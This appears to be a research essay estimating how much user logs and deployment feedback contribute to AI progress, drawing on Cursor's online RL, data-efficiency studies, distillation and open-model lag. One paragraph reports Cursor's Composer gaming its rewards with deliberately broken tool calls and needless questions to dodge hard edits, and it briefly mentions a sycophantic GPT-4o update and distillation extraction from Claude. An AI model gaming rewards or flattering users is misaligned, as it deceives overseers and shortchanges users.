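To measure how much users' corrections contributed to training, Jin and colleagues compared two groups of models that started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. They trained one group on answers that Llama had rewritten using the user's feedback. They trained the other on answers that Llama wrote from scratch to the same requests, without seeing the feedback or its earlier answer.

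| Training | Judged from the user's point of view | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Answers rewritten with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The first column of results shows how often a judge model, imitating the user, preferred the new model's answer to ChatGPT's original. The other two give scores on standard tests of general helpfulness. About 70% of the improvement on the first measure, and about 96% on the standard tests, came without any feedback. The corrections helped the model give particular users what they wanted but added very little to its general ability.

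Both groups still used real requests where a user had been unhappy with the answer. The log may therefore have helped both by showing where the model needed practice. The judges in these tests were also models, so if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, the tests may have understated what the feedback contributed.

The corrections helped little without a separate quality check. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard poor examples, including rewrites that scored worse than the originals. Without this filtering, training on the rewrites improved results on the user-based tests by only 2.5 points, instead of 23.4.

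Some of what looks like user feedback can also come from a model. *WildReward* (2026) describes training a reward model on labels for how satisfied users seemed. If a user's reply shows no clear attitude, the labelling instructions allow the model that assigns the labels to judge the quality of the answer instead, a judgment the developer could get without a user.

### What happened afterwards

Some of the most useful information in a log comes from what people do. For example, a programmer who deletes a suggestion has rejected it without writing any feedback. Cursor has published the most detailed accounts of training on this kind of information, although all the figures are self-reported.

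Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor uses accepted and rejected suggestions for reinforcement learning. The post's summary says that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

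If both figures compare the new model with the old one under similar use, users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. A simple reward, with invented numbers, shows how a model can learn to do this. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 1 point, a rejected one loses half a point, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

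p − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5,

which is positive only when p is above one third. The model therefore has to learn how likely people are to want each suggestion. A test suite can't tell it that, because a suggestion can be correct and still interrupt someone who was about to do something else.

Cursor does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. According to daily.dev, which summarises Cursor's account, the company turns billions of tokens of live use into rewards and releases an updated version every five hours. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit the rewards by issuing broken tool calls to avoid negative scores and asking unnecessary questions to put off difficult edits.

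The short interval between versions matters because a user's verdict applies only to the answer they saw. If a successor trained a year later writes a different repair for the accent bug, the old log doesn't show whether anyone would have kept it. A reward model trained on many old verdicts can estimate this, but it may be wrong about answers unlike those in the log. Cursor avoids much of the problem by collecting new verdicts on answers from a nearly current model. Its results are therefore better evidence for the value of current customers than for the value of a predecessor's stored records.

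Live use can also help a developer that never trains on it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more text that programmers accepted and kept. Whatever data its models were trained on, a company with users can try two candidates and see which one people prefer in practice.

### Doing without customers

Many techniques that developers relied on in 2026 require no answers or ratings from users. One is merging specialist models by on-policy distillation. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, and NVIDIA used more than ten specialists as teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. For GLM-5, the teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, and the distillation restored skills that later training had weakened.

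A teacher model scores every token, while most users give no feedback on most answers. Training with a teacher model can still use customers' requests, but the feedback comes from the developer's own models.

Cursor also uses a technique that resembles the hindsight method but doesn't need a user. When training Composer 2.5, it added a hint describing the behaviour it wanted to the model's context, then trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. The hint replaces the user's complaint. This works for faults the developer already knows about, but a complaint can also reveal a fault nobody at the company had noticed.

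Microsoft has access to a great deal of usage data through products such as Copilot. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes pretraining a model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, with no material that the company had generated with language models. Microsoft also excluded private customer data and data from its products, except where users had opted in or an agreement allowed it. One of the project's principles was that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", and the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first seeing examples of reasoning.

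The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft considers it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6. So a developer can build a strong reasoning model with little or no text from older models, although this one was not the best of its time. The statement about customer data covers only pretraining, and customers' requests and corrections would probably be more useful in later stages of training.

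Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that training has to resemble real use closely. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he bets that a random sample of the training environments for Anthropic's Mythos models would look very different from how people use them. He thinks skills transfer from training to real use, helped by a small amount of data focused on the real world. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objects that even very clever people do badly in fields they don't know. He doubts that practice on automatically checked tasks would prepare a model to run a company or persuade a politician. Greenblatt expects models to learn such work on the job, as they already do with unfamiliar codebases.

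Greenblatt is guessing about another company's training data, and Patel's examples go well beyond what current models do. But Greenblatt's view is compatible with most of the evidence on user logs. Real requests can show a developer what its models should practise, and a fairly small sample may be enough. Most of the practice can then happen without customers.

A developer evidently doesn't need to release a model widely before it can train a strong successor. Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, so relatively few customers can have produced records with it. Yet in the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt treated the later Mythos 5 as the best model then available, except perhaps for something inside Anthropic.

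This is weak evidence that customer records are unnecessary. Other Claude models were widely used throughout, and Anthropic could have trained Mythos 5 on those conversations. The few organisations with access to the Preview, and Anthropic's own employees, may have given it unusually difficult work, which could be more valuable than many more ordinary chats. The two Mythos models may also share a base model, in which case much of the Preview's ability would have carried over in the weights. Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5, which came out soon after Mythos 5, lists customers' chats and coding sessions among its possible sources.

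## How much of the improvement between generations does this explain?

A developer could measure the contribution of deployment data by training the same model twice, once with that data and once without, using the same computing budget and the same other data. Both runs would have to be large, because some changes that help a small model do little for a big one. No developer appears to have published such a comparison, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence.

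Even this experiment's result would depend on what replaces the logs in the training data. Replacing them with web text would show what the logs add over ordinary text, while replacing them with the old model's answers to invented requests would show what the users add. The result also depends on the model's other training data. Suppose a model scores 60 with neither customer logs nor answers sampled from the old model, 66 with only the logs, 67 with only the sampled answers, and 69 with both. The logs add six points for a developer that doesn't sample its old models and two points for one that does. OpenAI does sample its older models, so the relevant figure for OpenAI would be the gain from adding logs to sampled answers.

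Developers probably know part of the answer. Microsoft AI wanted to be able to test every decision about MAI-Thinking-1, partly through ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. Willison (2025) quotes an account of OpenAI in which most ideas start as small experiments and researchers adjust the mix of data as much as the algorithms. A developer that works this way has very likely trained at least a small model without its user data.

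MAI-Thinking-1 is the nearest public example of a strong model whose pretraining left out text from older models, but there is no otherwise identical model to compare it with. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Singh says web text makes up 15% of MAI-Thinking-1's training mix, compared with roughly 85% of GPT-3's. Comparing MAI-Thinking-1 with a rival's model would therefore combine the effect of using less web text with the effect of leaving out synthetic data. Singh favours synthetic data but considers the question unsettled.

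### What newer data did for small models

The best public measurement of what data contributes comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which the podcast host Patel and his co-author Han published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and a public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far larger web crawls, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

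Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of recipes and collections, using five computing budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because prediction errors weren't comparable between models that had learned from different text.

Each improvement was expressed as a compute efficiency gain. If training to a certain score takes 10¹⁹ FLOP with the old data and 10¹⁸ with the new data, the gain is tenfold. At the largest compute budget, six years of better data brought a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. These are equivalent to factors of 1.51 and 1.24 per year.

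Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Because efficiency gains multiply, it is fairer to compare them by counting doublings. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and recipes about 1.9, so by this count data supplied roughly two-thirds of the progress. Dividing 12.0 by 3.7 gives 3.24, which makes data look more dominant than it was.

Even that share is uncertain, because the gains from data and recipes overlap. Multiplied together, they come to a factor of 44, but when Patel and Han changed the data and the recipe at the same time, they measured a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the whole period. Crediting data with its full factor of 12.0 leaves only 1.25 for recipes, while crediting recipes with their full 3.7 leaves about 4 for data. Data's share of the doublings is therefore anywhere from half to nine-tenths,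 depending on which is counted first. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, since adding them accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores at one of the budgets, but that independence evidently doesn't carry over neatly to savings in computation.

The models were also very small. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters on six billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would take about 600,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less at that scale. A small model has limited capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can take in a good deal of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same text many times.

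Recipes may contribute more than the experiment shows. Many changes to architectures and optimisers keep very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, even though they don't save computation in small runs. These changes let developers use budgets they otherwise couldn't.

The Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, which is older and much smaller. Patel and Han attribute this to OLMES testing little of what the Pile's extra sources teach. Any gain from data is measured on particular tests, and data that resembles a test has an advantage on it. User logs closely resemble what customers do with a model, so training on them might improve performance on those tasks more than on multiple-choice science questions.

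The experiment includes no conversations between users and deployed models, no synthetic data, and no data from paid experts. Most of its datasets are selected from Common Crawl, which any company can download and filter, even if it has no customers. The study is good evidence that training data matters, at least for small models, but it didn't test whether deployment logs improve them.

### Why the estimates conflict

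Beren Millidge had earlier proposed almost the same experiment. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he argued that forecasters wrongly credit algorithms with whatever improvement computation can't explain. His best example is the Qwen3 models, which have nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and better targeted, and included a lot of synthetic mathematics and code. But Millidge was writing from experience and offered no measurements, and Qwen3's makers also used more computation.

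Hans Gundlach and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Anson Ho's review in Epoch AI's newsletter, they traced most of the measured gain to just two changes. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The other was the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, which changed how developers divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text.

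Both changes help more as compute budgets grow. In small experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterwards would therefore have seemed to make algorithmic progress every year if it kept using more compute. Gundlach and colleagues could explain about a 6,900-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, out of an estimated total of 22,000-fold. That leaves a factor of about three for everything else, including better data.

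The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, and chose the best model size for every compute budget, so even their 2019 recipe benefits from the Chinchilla correction. Their comparison therefore leaves out both of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, but training data can greatly improve a model's mathematics while hardly changing its predictions of ordinary web pages. They also extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments no larger than 10¹⁸.

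Other researchers use records of released models to estimate how quickly the training computation needed to reach a given performance falls. Ho lists central estimates between a 3-fold and a 20-fold reduction per year, with error ranges that run from 1.1 to 300. He guesses about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

These estimates are so wide partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. With so few data points, comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, efficiency would increase 244-million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Most of the studies also assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given moment. Ho made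 this assumption in one of his own papers, and a critic calculated that it could have made his estimate of the growth rate up to nine times too high.

Distillation creates an accounting problem that matters more here. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the computation used to train BERT. A study that counts only the student's computation records a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, even though DistilBERT also depended on the computation used to train BERT. Similarly, any ability a new model gets from its predecessor is counted as a software improvement, because the new model's total leaves out the computation used to train the predecessor.

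Inheritance could therefore account for a good part of the measured progress. But Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Such exclusions are hard to make reliably, because developers often don't disclose which models were trained this way. Ho also notes that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper to reach but does not by itself raise the highest level. He thinks it is probably less important for frontier models, though he sees some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5.

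In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes distinguishes expert data from distillation. He thinks data from paid experts improves the best models, because companies would hardly spend billions of dollars a year on it otherwise. He uses distillation mainly to explain why small models keep getting better, and why the computation needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. Small models learn from the largest ones, so they improve as the largest ones do. He attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018 to improvements in the learning algorithm itself, excluding the Transformer and its tuning.

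Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, roughly 1/600 of the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes suggests splitting that 600-fold reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering that fits the code to the hardware, and 8 for better data. Leaving hardware aside, better data accounts for about 45% of the reduction, measured in doublings, which is near the bottom of the range from Patel and Han.

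The agreement only weakly supports Byrnes's account, because he chose the numbers to show that it could fit the total. He also says he has no experience training language models. Nanochat's better data is filtered educational web text, so this comparison also leaves out user logs.

### Reasoning text in ordinary answers

Another approach is to look for traces of older models in what newer ones write. Pratyush Maini did this in 2025 with a question about a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 trying to find one anyway. It may offer a tropical fish, correct itself and then make another mistake.

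Maini's *Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data* examines why models that aren't supposed to reason at length had started "thinking out loud". gwern's *'knowledge distillation' directory* describes it as measuring the rise of reasoning data at OpenAI between June 2023 and August 2025. A reasoning model such as o1 works through a problem in a long draft, where it often stops, expresses doubt and tries something else. Finished human writing rarely contains this, since authors delete their false starts. So if a developer's ordinary chat models begin to correct themselves mid-answer, and later ones do it more, the developer has probably been adding reasoning models' drafts to its training text.

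The habit may have another source. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen, a blogger who thinks the model splits the word into "sea" and "horse", drifts towards sea creatures and picks the fish. The most likely continuation is then a correction, because in the text that models learn from, people very often make a statement and then correct it. If he is right, the model could have learned the habit from forum posts and transcripts of speech, without any output from an older model.

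Experiments with open models support Maini's explanation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured how often models write "wait", which reasoning models often use to begin a correction. In OLMo-3, whose training stages are public, the rate was at most 0.04 per thousand tokens in pretraining. It was 4.03, at least a hundred times higher, after midtraining that included drafts written by reasoning models. The older OLMo-2 hardly used the word, and the models made from it in other training stages never did.

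Reinforcement learning alone doesn't seem to create the habit of writing "wait". When researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning without first showing it any worked reasoning, the model still didn't use the word on any of the five tests. This matters for Maini's argument because, if reinforcement learning alone could create the habit, each new model might have developed it during its own reinforcement learning.

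The word shows that reasoning text was present, but it is a very poor measure of how much there was. In one experiment, a small Qwen model was fine-tuned on just 512 solutions in which every sentence opened with a chosen word, and then trained with reinforcement learning. When the word was "Next", only 12% of the habit survived. Later training can therefore erase most of a trace, and two models that learned from the same amount of reasoning text may show it to very different degrees.

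We also can't tell from the trace who wrote the text. OpenAI could have sampled its reasoning models on problems it chose, saved the work those models did for customers, or collected drafts that people had posted online. Sampling seems to me the most likely main source, because of cost and control, but the seahorse example isn't enough to confirm that.

It also does not show how much the models gained. The newsletter The Kaitchup reported that models labelled "Instruct", which answer without first writing a long draft, began to do much better on hard mathematics and science tests in late 2025. Training on the drafts of reasoning models would explain this, but more reinforcement learning would too.

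### Releases that share a base

If two releases share a base model, the difference between them can't come from a larger pretraining run or from better web text in that run. It is therefore useful to know which releases share a base model.

Outsiders can investigate a model's training by asking it when well-known people died and plotting the share of correct answers by month of death. Accuracy drops for deaths near the end of the period the training text covers, and earlier dips and bumps in the curve reflect what the text contained. Two models with the same dips probably had the same pretraining. A bump in accuracy for later deaths suggests that the developer added newer text in midtraining.

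Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training, infers from such curves that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 share one original base, as o3 probably does. GPT-5.2's curve has no dip in late 2023, so he thinks it has a new base. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.2, used GPT-4o's base. GPT-5.2's stated knowledge cutoff is August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, and OpenAI charged more for it. Both facts fit a new and larger base, but midtraining could also explain the later cutoff, and OpenAI could simply have raised its price.

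The curves are imperfect evidence, because a developer that trained a new base on the same old text would get much the same curve. A model may also refuse to give a date, or assume that it is still mid-2024 and deny a later death that it has read about. Cloud and colleagues studied hidden traits that pass mainly between models with a common origin, and these traits offer a partial check. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass them to each other, but this may show only that both started from the same random weights before pretraining.

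If Nesov is right, about a year and a half of improvement at OpenAI came from training after the original pretraining run. Some of the gains were large. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and by 22 on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science.

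These gains didn't need much more total compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training. Before the first reasoning models, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, using ten times as much compute for post-training would raise the total by only 9%.

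"Later training" still includes midtraining, expert demonstrations, reinforcement learning, sampled answers and user logs. Saved answers from GPT-4o are unlikely to explain much of the jump to o1-preview, because GPT-4o's customers had not been receiving long chains of reasoning that o1 could copy. However, their requests might have supplied problems for o1 to practise on.

The step from o1 to o3 is gwern's example of inheritance. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors from o3 than from o1 on difficult real-world tasks. If o1 made major errors on 25 tasks in 100, o3 would make them on 20. That difference reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models, including any use of o1's solutions, so on this measure the net benefit of inheritance could be at most five tasks, unless other changes made o3 worse.

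Comparing versions can also obscure how much each cause contributed. Nesov suspects that OpenAI releases a new base model after only a little reinforcement learning, then adds more over several versions. On his account, GPT-5.4 was an older base model with a lot of reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.5 was a better one with less. The small step between them would then combine a large gain from the better base model with a loss from less reinforcement learning.

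### The candidate causes

| Cause | Best evidence | Can it have a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Barnett's figure of 4.2-fold growth a year; GPT-5 improved with less than GPT-4.5 | Its growth, yes; its share of the improvement, no |
| Recipes | Patel and Han: a gain of 3.7 over six years; Gundlach and colleagues: mostly two changes | Yes, for small models |
| Web data | Patel and Han: a gain of 12.0 over six years | Yes, for small models and easy tests |
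| Expert data | Developers' spending, and Byrnes's argument from it | Only the spending |
| Reinforcement learning | o1-preview's lead of 43 points over GPT-4o | On some tests, if the base was the same; other later training is mixed in |
| Sampling of older models | DeepSeek's small models, which learned from R1's text; "wait" in OLMo-3 | Yes, for small models; no, at the frontier |
| User logs | Cursor's acceptance rates; experiments with WildChat | For single products and small models only |

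Developers spend heavily on expert data. Latent Space (2026), a podcast, reports that Handshake, one of the sellers, built a business with nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue in about a year. This spending suggests that developers can't get everything they need from their own logs. It doesn't show that the logs are worth less than expert data, since developers pay their customers nothing for them.

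Some generous assumptions give a rough ceiling for the contribution of user logs. If computation grows 4.2-fold a year and better software multiplies its effect by between 2 and 50, as Ho guesses, then software supplies between a third and three-quarters of the total, again counting in doublings. If data supplies between half and nine-tenths of the software gains, as in the small models of Patel and Han, then data of every kind, including user logs, accounts for between a sixth and two-thirds of all progress.

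User logs are only one source of the progress that comes from data, alongside web text, expert data, practice tasks and the sampled answers of older models. Even on the figures most favourable to data, user logs would have to contribute more than all the other data combined to explain over a third of total progress. That seems unlikely, given how well Microsoft did with hardly any inherited text and how much developers spend on other sources. No public evidence rules out a contribution close to zero, and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that badly used feedback can make a model worse.

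The evidence is therefore consistent with deployment data explaining anywhere from about none to about a third of the improvement in general ability in a typical frontier generation. This range is not a confidence interval, and its midpoint is not a best guess. A forecaster would learn nothing about GPT-6 Astra from a more exact figure calculated from these sources. For example, users' corrections supplied about 4% of the improvement on standard tests in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, and 4% of two-thirds is just under 3%. But that calculation combines one eight-billion-parameter model, a set of much smaller models and Ho's guess about the whole industry.

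The range is partly due to differences over what counts as a contribution. If a developer takes a customer's request, builds a reinforcement learning task from it and discards the old answer, one analyst could attribute the resulting improvement to the log and another to reinforcement learning. Counting such tasks raises the estimate, while counting only the old model's saved answers moves it towards zero. For a narrow product, the share can be much higher than a third. For example, most of the improvement from one version of Cursor Tab to the next may come from records of its use.

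## Why does similar data keep developers close together?

Deployment data could keep rival developers close together even if it adds only a little to each generation of models, provided they all learn much the same things from it. OpenAI and Anthropic could each learn to fix the accent bug from their own users, or both buy a demonstration of the fix from the same contractor. One company could train on a repair that the other's model wrote, after paying for the answer or finding it online. The maker of a code editor that offers both companies' models could see which repair the programmer kept. Contracts restrict some of these channels much more than others, and the strength of the evidence for each also varies widely.

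### Four channels

People bring broken code, cover letters and spreadsheets to every assistant, so developers' records probably overlap a good deal even if no developer copies another. No agreement between rivals restricts how a developer uses its own records, so the only limits are its promises to its users. But the overlap is far from complete. Suh and Chang could often tell from users' messages alone which dataset a conversation came from.

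Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also miss much of the data from their own models' use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. If a programmer uses Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, through an outside host, Moonshot presumably never sees the conversation. Yet Moonshot's models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones, which suggests that a developer can keep up without seeing most of its models' use.

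Developers can also buy similar training data from the same vendors. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren Millidge (2026) says that Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The contracts seem to be mostly private. An exclusive deal could stop a vendor from selling the same solution to two developers, but the vendor could still ask the same chemist to write a similar one for its next customer. Shared vendors probably matter most among American developers. Millidge thinks Chinese developers prefer to learn from other companies' models because it costs far less than hiring experts, and says his own company, Zyphra, does the same. The spending shows that developers want expert data, but there is little direct evidence that shared vendors make their models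 more alike.

A developer that is behind can get answers from a rival's model by paying for access or by collecting answers that people have posted on the web. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that such terms have existed for years and that nobody has enforced them against smaller developers.

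Whether a developer may train on another model's text depends on which model wrote it. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The piece points out that this was legal, while using GPT's or Claude's answers in the same way would have broken their terms of service. If Kimi was trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's ability may have reached an American rival that never broke Anthropic's rules.

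The remaining channel is a product that sends work to several developers' models. Suppose a programmer using Cursor asks Claude to fix the accent bug, rejects the result and switches to a GPT model, whose fix stays in the code. Anthropic can see at most that its model's fix failed, and OpenAI that its model's fix worked. Cursor has both answers and knows which one the programmer preferred. The developers' terms can forbid Cursor from training a competing model on the answers, but Cursor can still learn, for example, which tasks people find hard, which model handles them best and whether the final code passed its tests.

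SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought Cursor in 2026, and OpenAI then announced a plan to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor was already becoming a rival itself, having announced a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Ending access stops new GPT answers from reaching a product that a direct rival owns, but Cursor keeps the records it already has, and programmers will go on supplying requests and edits whichever models they use. An improvement in later Grok models wouldn't show how much those records helped, because SpaceX also has a great deal of computing power and could have improved Grok without them. Nobody appears to have published a test that separates the effect of the records from that of the computing power.

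### A simple model of the lag

Suppose a follower learns whatever the leader has released after a delay of d months. If L(t) is the leader's capability in month t, the follower's capability is

F(t) = L(t − d).

The lag is always d, however fast the leader moves. But if the leader gains g points a month, the gap in capability is

L(t) − F(t) = g · d.

If the leader gains 1.2 points a month and the follower is five months behind, the follower trails by six points. If the leader doubles its speed and the delay stays at five months, the follower trails by 12 points.

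The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a leader five months ahead can handle tasks 2.4 times as long as the follower's. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 5.7 times as long.

Collecting a rival's answers seems to account for very little of the delay. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was extracting answers from Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Training takes longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an example of how long a new training run takes, and a developer also has to work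 out which data and methods help.

The delay also starts only when the leader releases a model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. A follower that matched GPT-4 five months after its release would have reached that level about 12 months after OpenAI did internally.

Followers do research of their own, too, and this changes the result. Suppose a follower gains o points a month by itself and also closes a fraction s of the remaining gap each month. The gap stops changing when

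g = o + s · gap.

The steady gap is therefore (g − o) / s, and dividing by g gives the steady lag in months:

lag = (1 − o/g) / s.

If the follower's own research moves half as fast as the leader's and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month, the follower settles five months behind. If the leader then doubles its speed but the follower's own research doesn't get faster, the lag grows to 7.5 months and the gap triples from six points to 18. So for the lag to stay steady while progress speeds up, followers must either speed up their own research or rely almost entirely on copying.

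The formula also shows why a steady lag is weak evidence about its cause. A follower that did no research but closed a fifth of the gap each month would also be five months behind.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed the best closed ones by a roughly constant amount of time. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale. To build the index, Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability, choosing the values that best predict all the scores together. Models can therefore be compared even if they took different tests.

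The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used this method to score Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The model's preliminary score was 155.5 (90% confidence interval 153.9 to 158.2), between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro. The best American models scored about 160 at the time, so the gap was close to the six points in the example above.

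The answer depends heavily on the test. The table also includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and results from Cloutier and colleagues and from 17 individual benchmarks. The last three rows compare open models with closed ones, while the others compare Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons are nearly the same because most leading open models are Chinese.

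| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch's index, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's index, fitted trend lines | 6.1 |
| SemiAnalysis's agent tests | 4.8 to 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The questions on private benchmarks are secret, so developers can't easily train towards them. The lag is longer on these benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that followers have tuned their models to public tests, on purpose or by accident. Part of the difference could also come from how the tests are run. People who run private tests on open models often use outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

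The sources disagree more about how the lag is changing than about how long it is now. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks it is holding steady at about six months. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues find that followers are catching up faster.

They divide the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era and the current agent era. In each, a leading developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. They measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of the era. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. By their measure, the time has halved with each era.

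Three eras are very few for a trend, and each figure depends on the choice of tests and starting models. The result could also reflect more frequent releases rather than a shorter lag. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first. If a leader releases many small improvements instead of one large one, the first model of an era is a smaller step, so followers match it sooner even if they are as far behind the newest model as ever.

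A better test will come when Chinese models match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. scaling01 projects that this will happen in March 2027. The lag would then be 11 months, about twice the lag on Epoch's index for Kimi K3, whereas in the simple lag model the two should be equal. If the projection is right, the lag is getting longer, at least for a model as far above the earlier trend as Mythos Preview. The projected lag ranges from roughly nine to 14 months and assumes that Chinese developers continue at their recent pace.

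### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms by extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, apparently for reinforcement learning. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a US House of Representatives committee in which OpenAI made similar accusations earlier that month.

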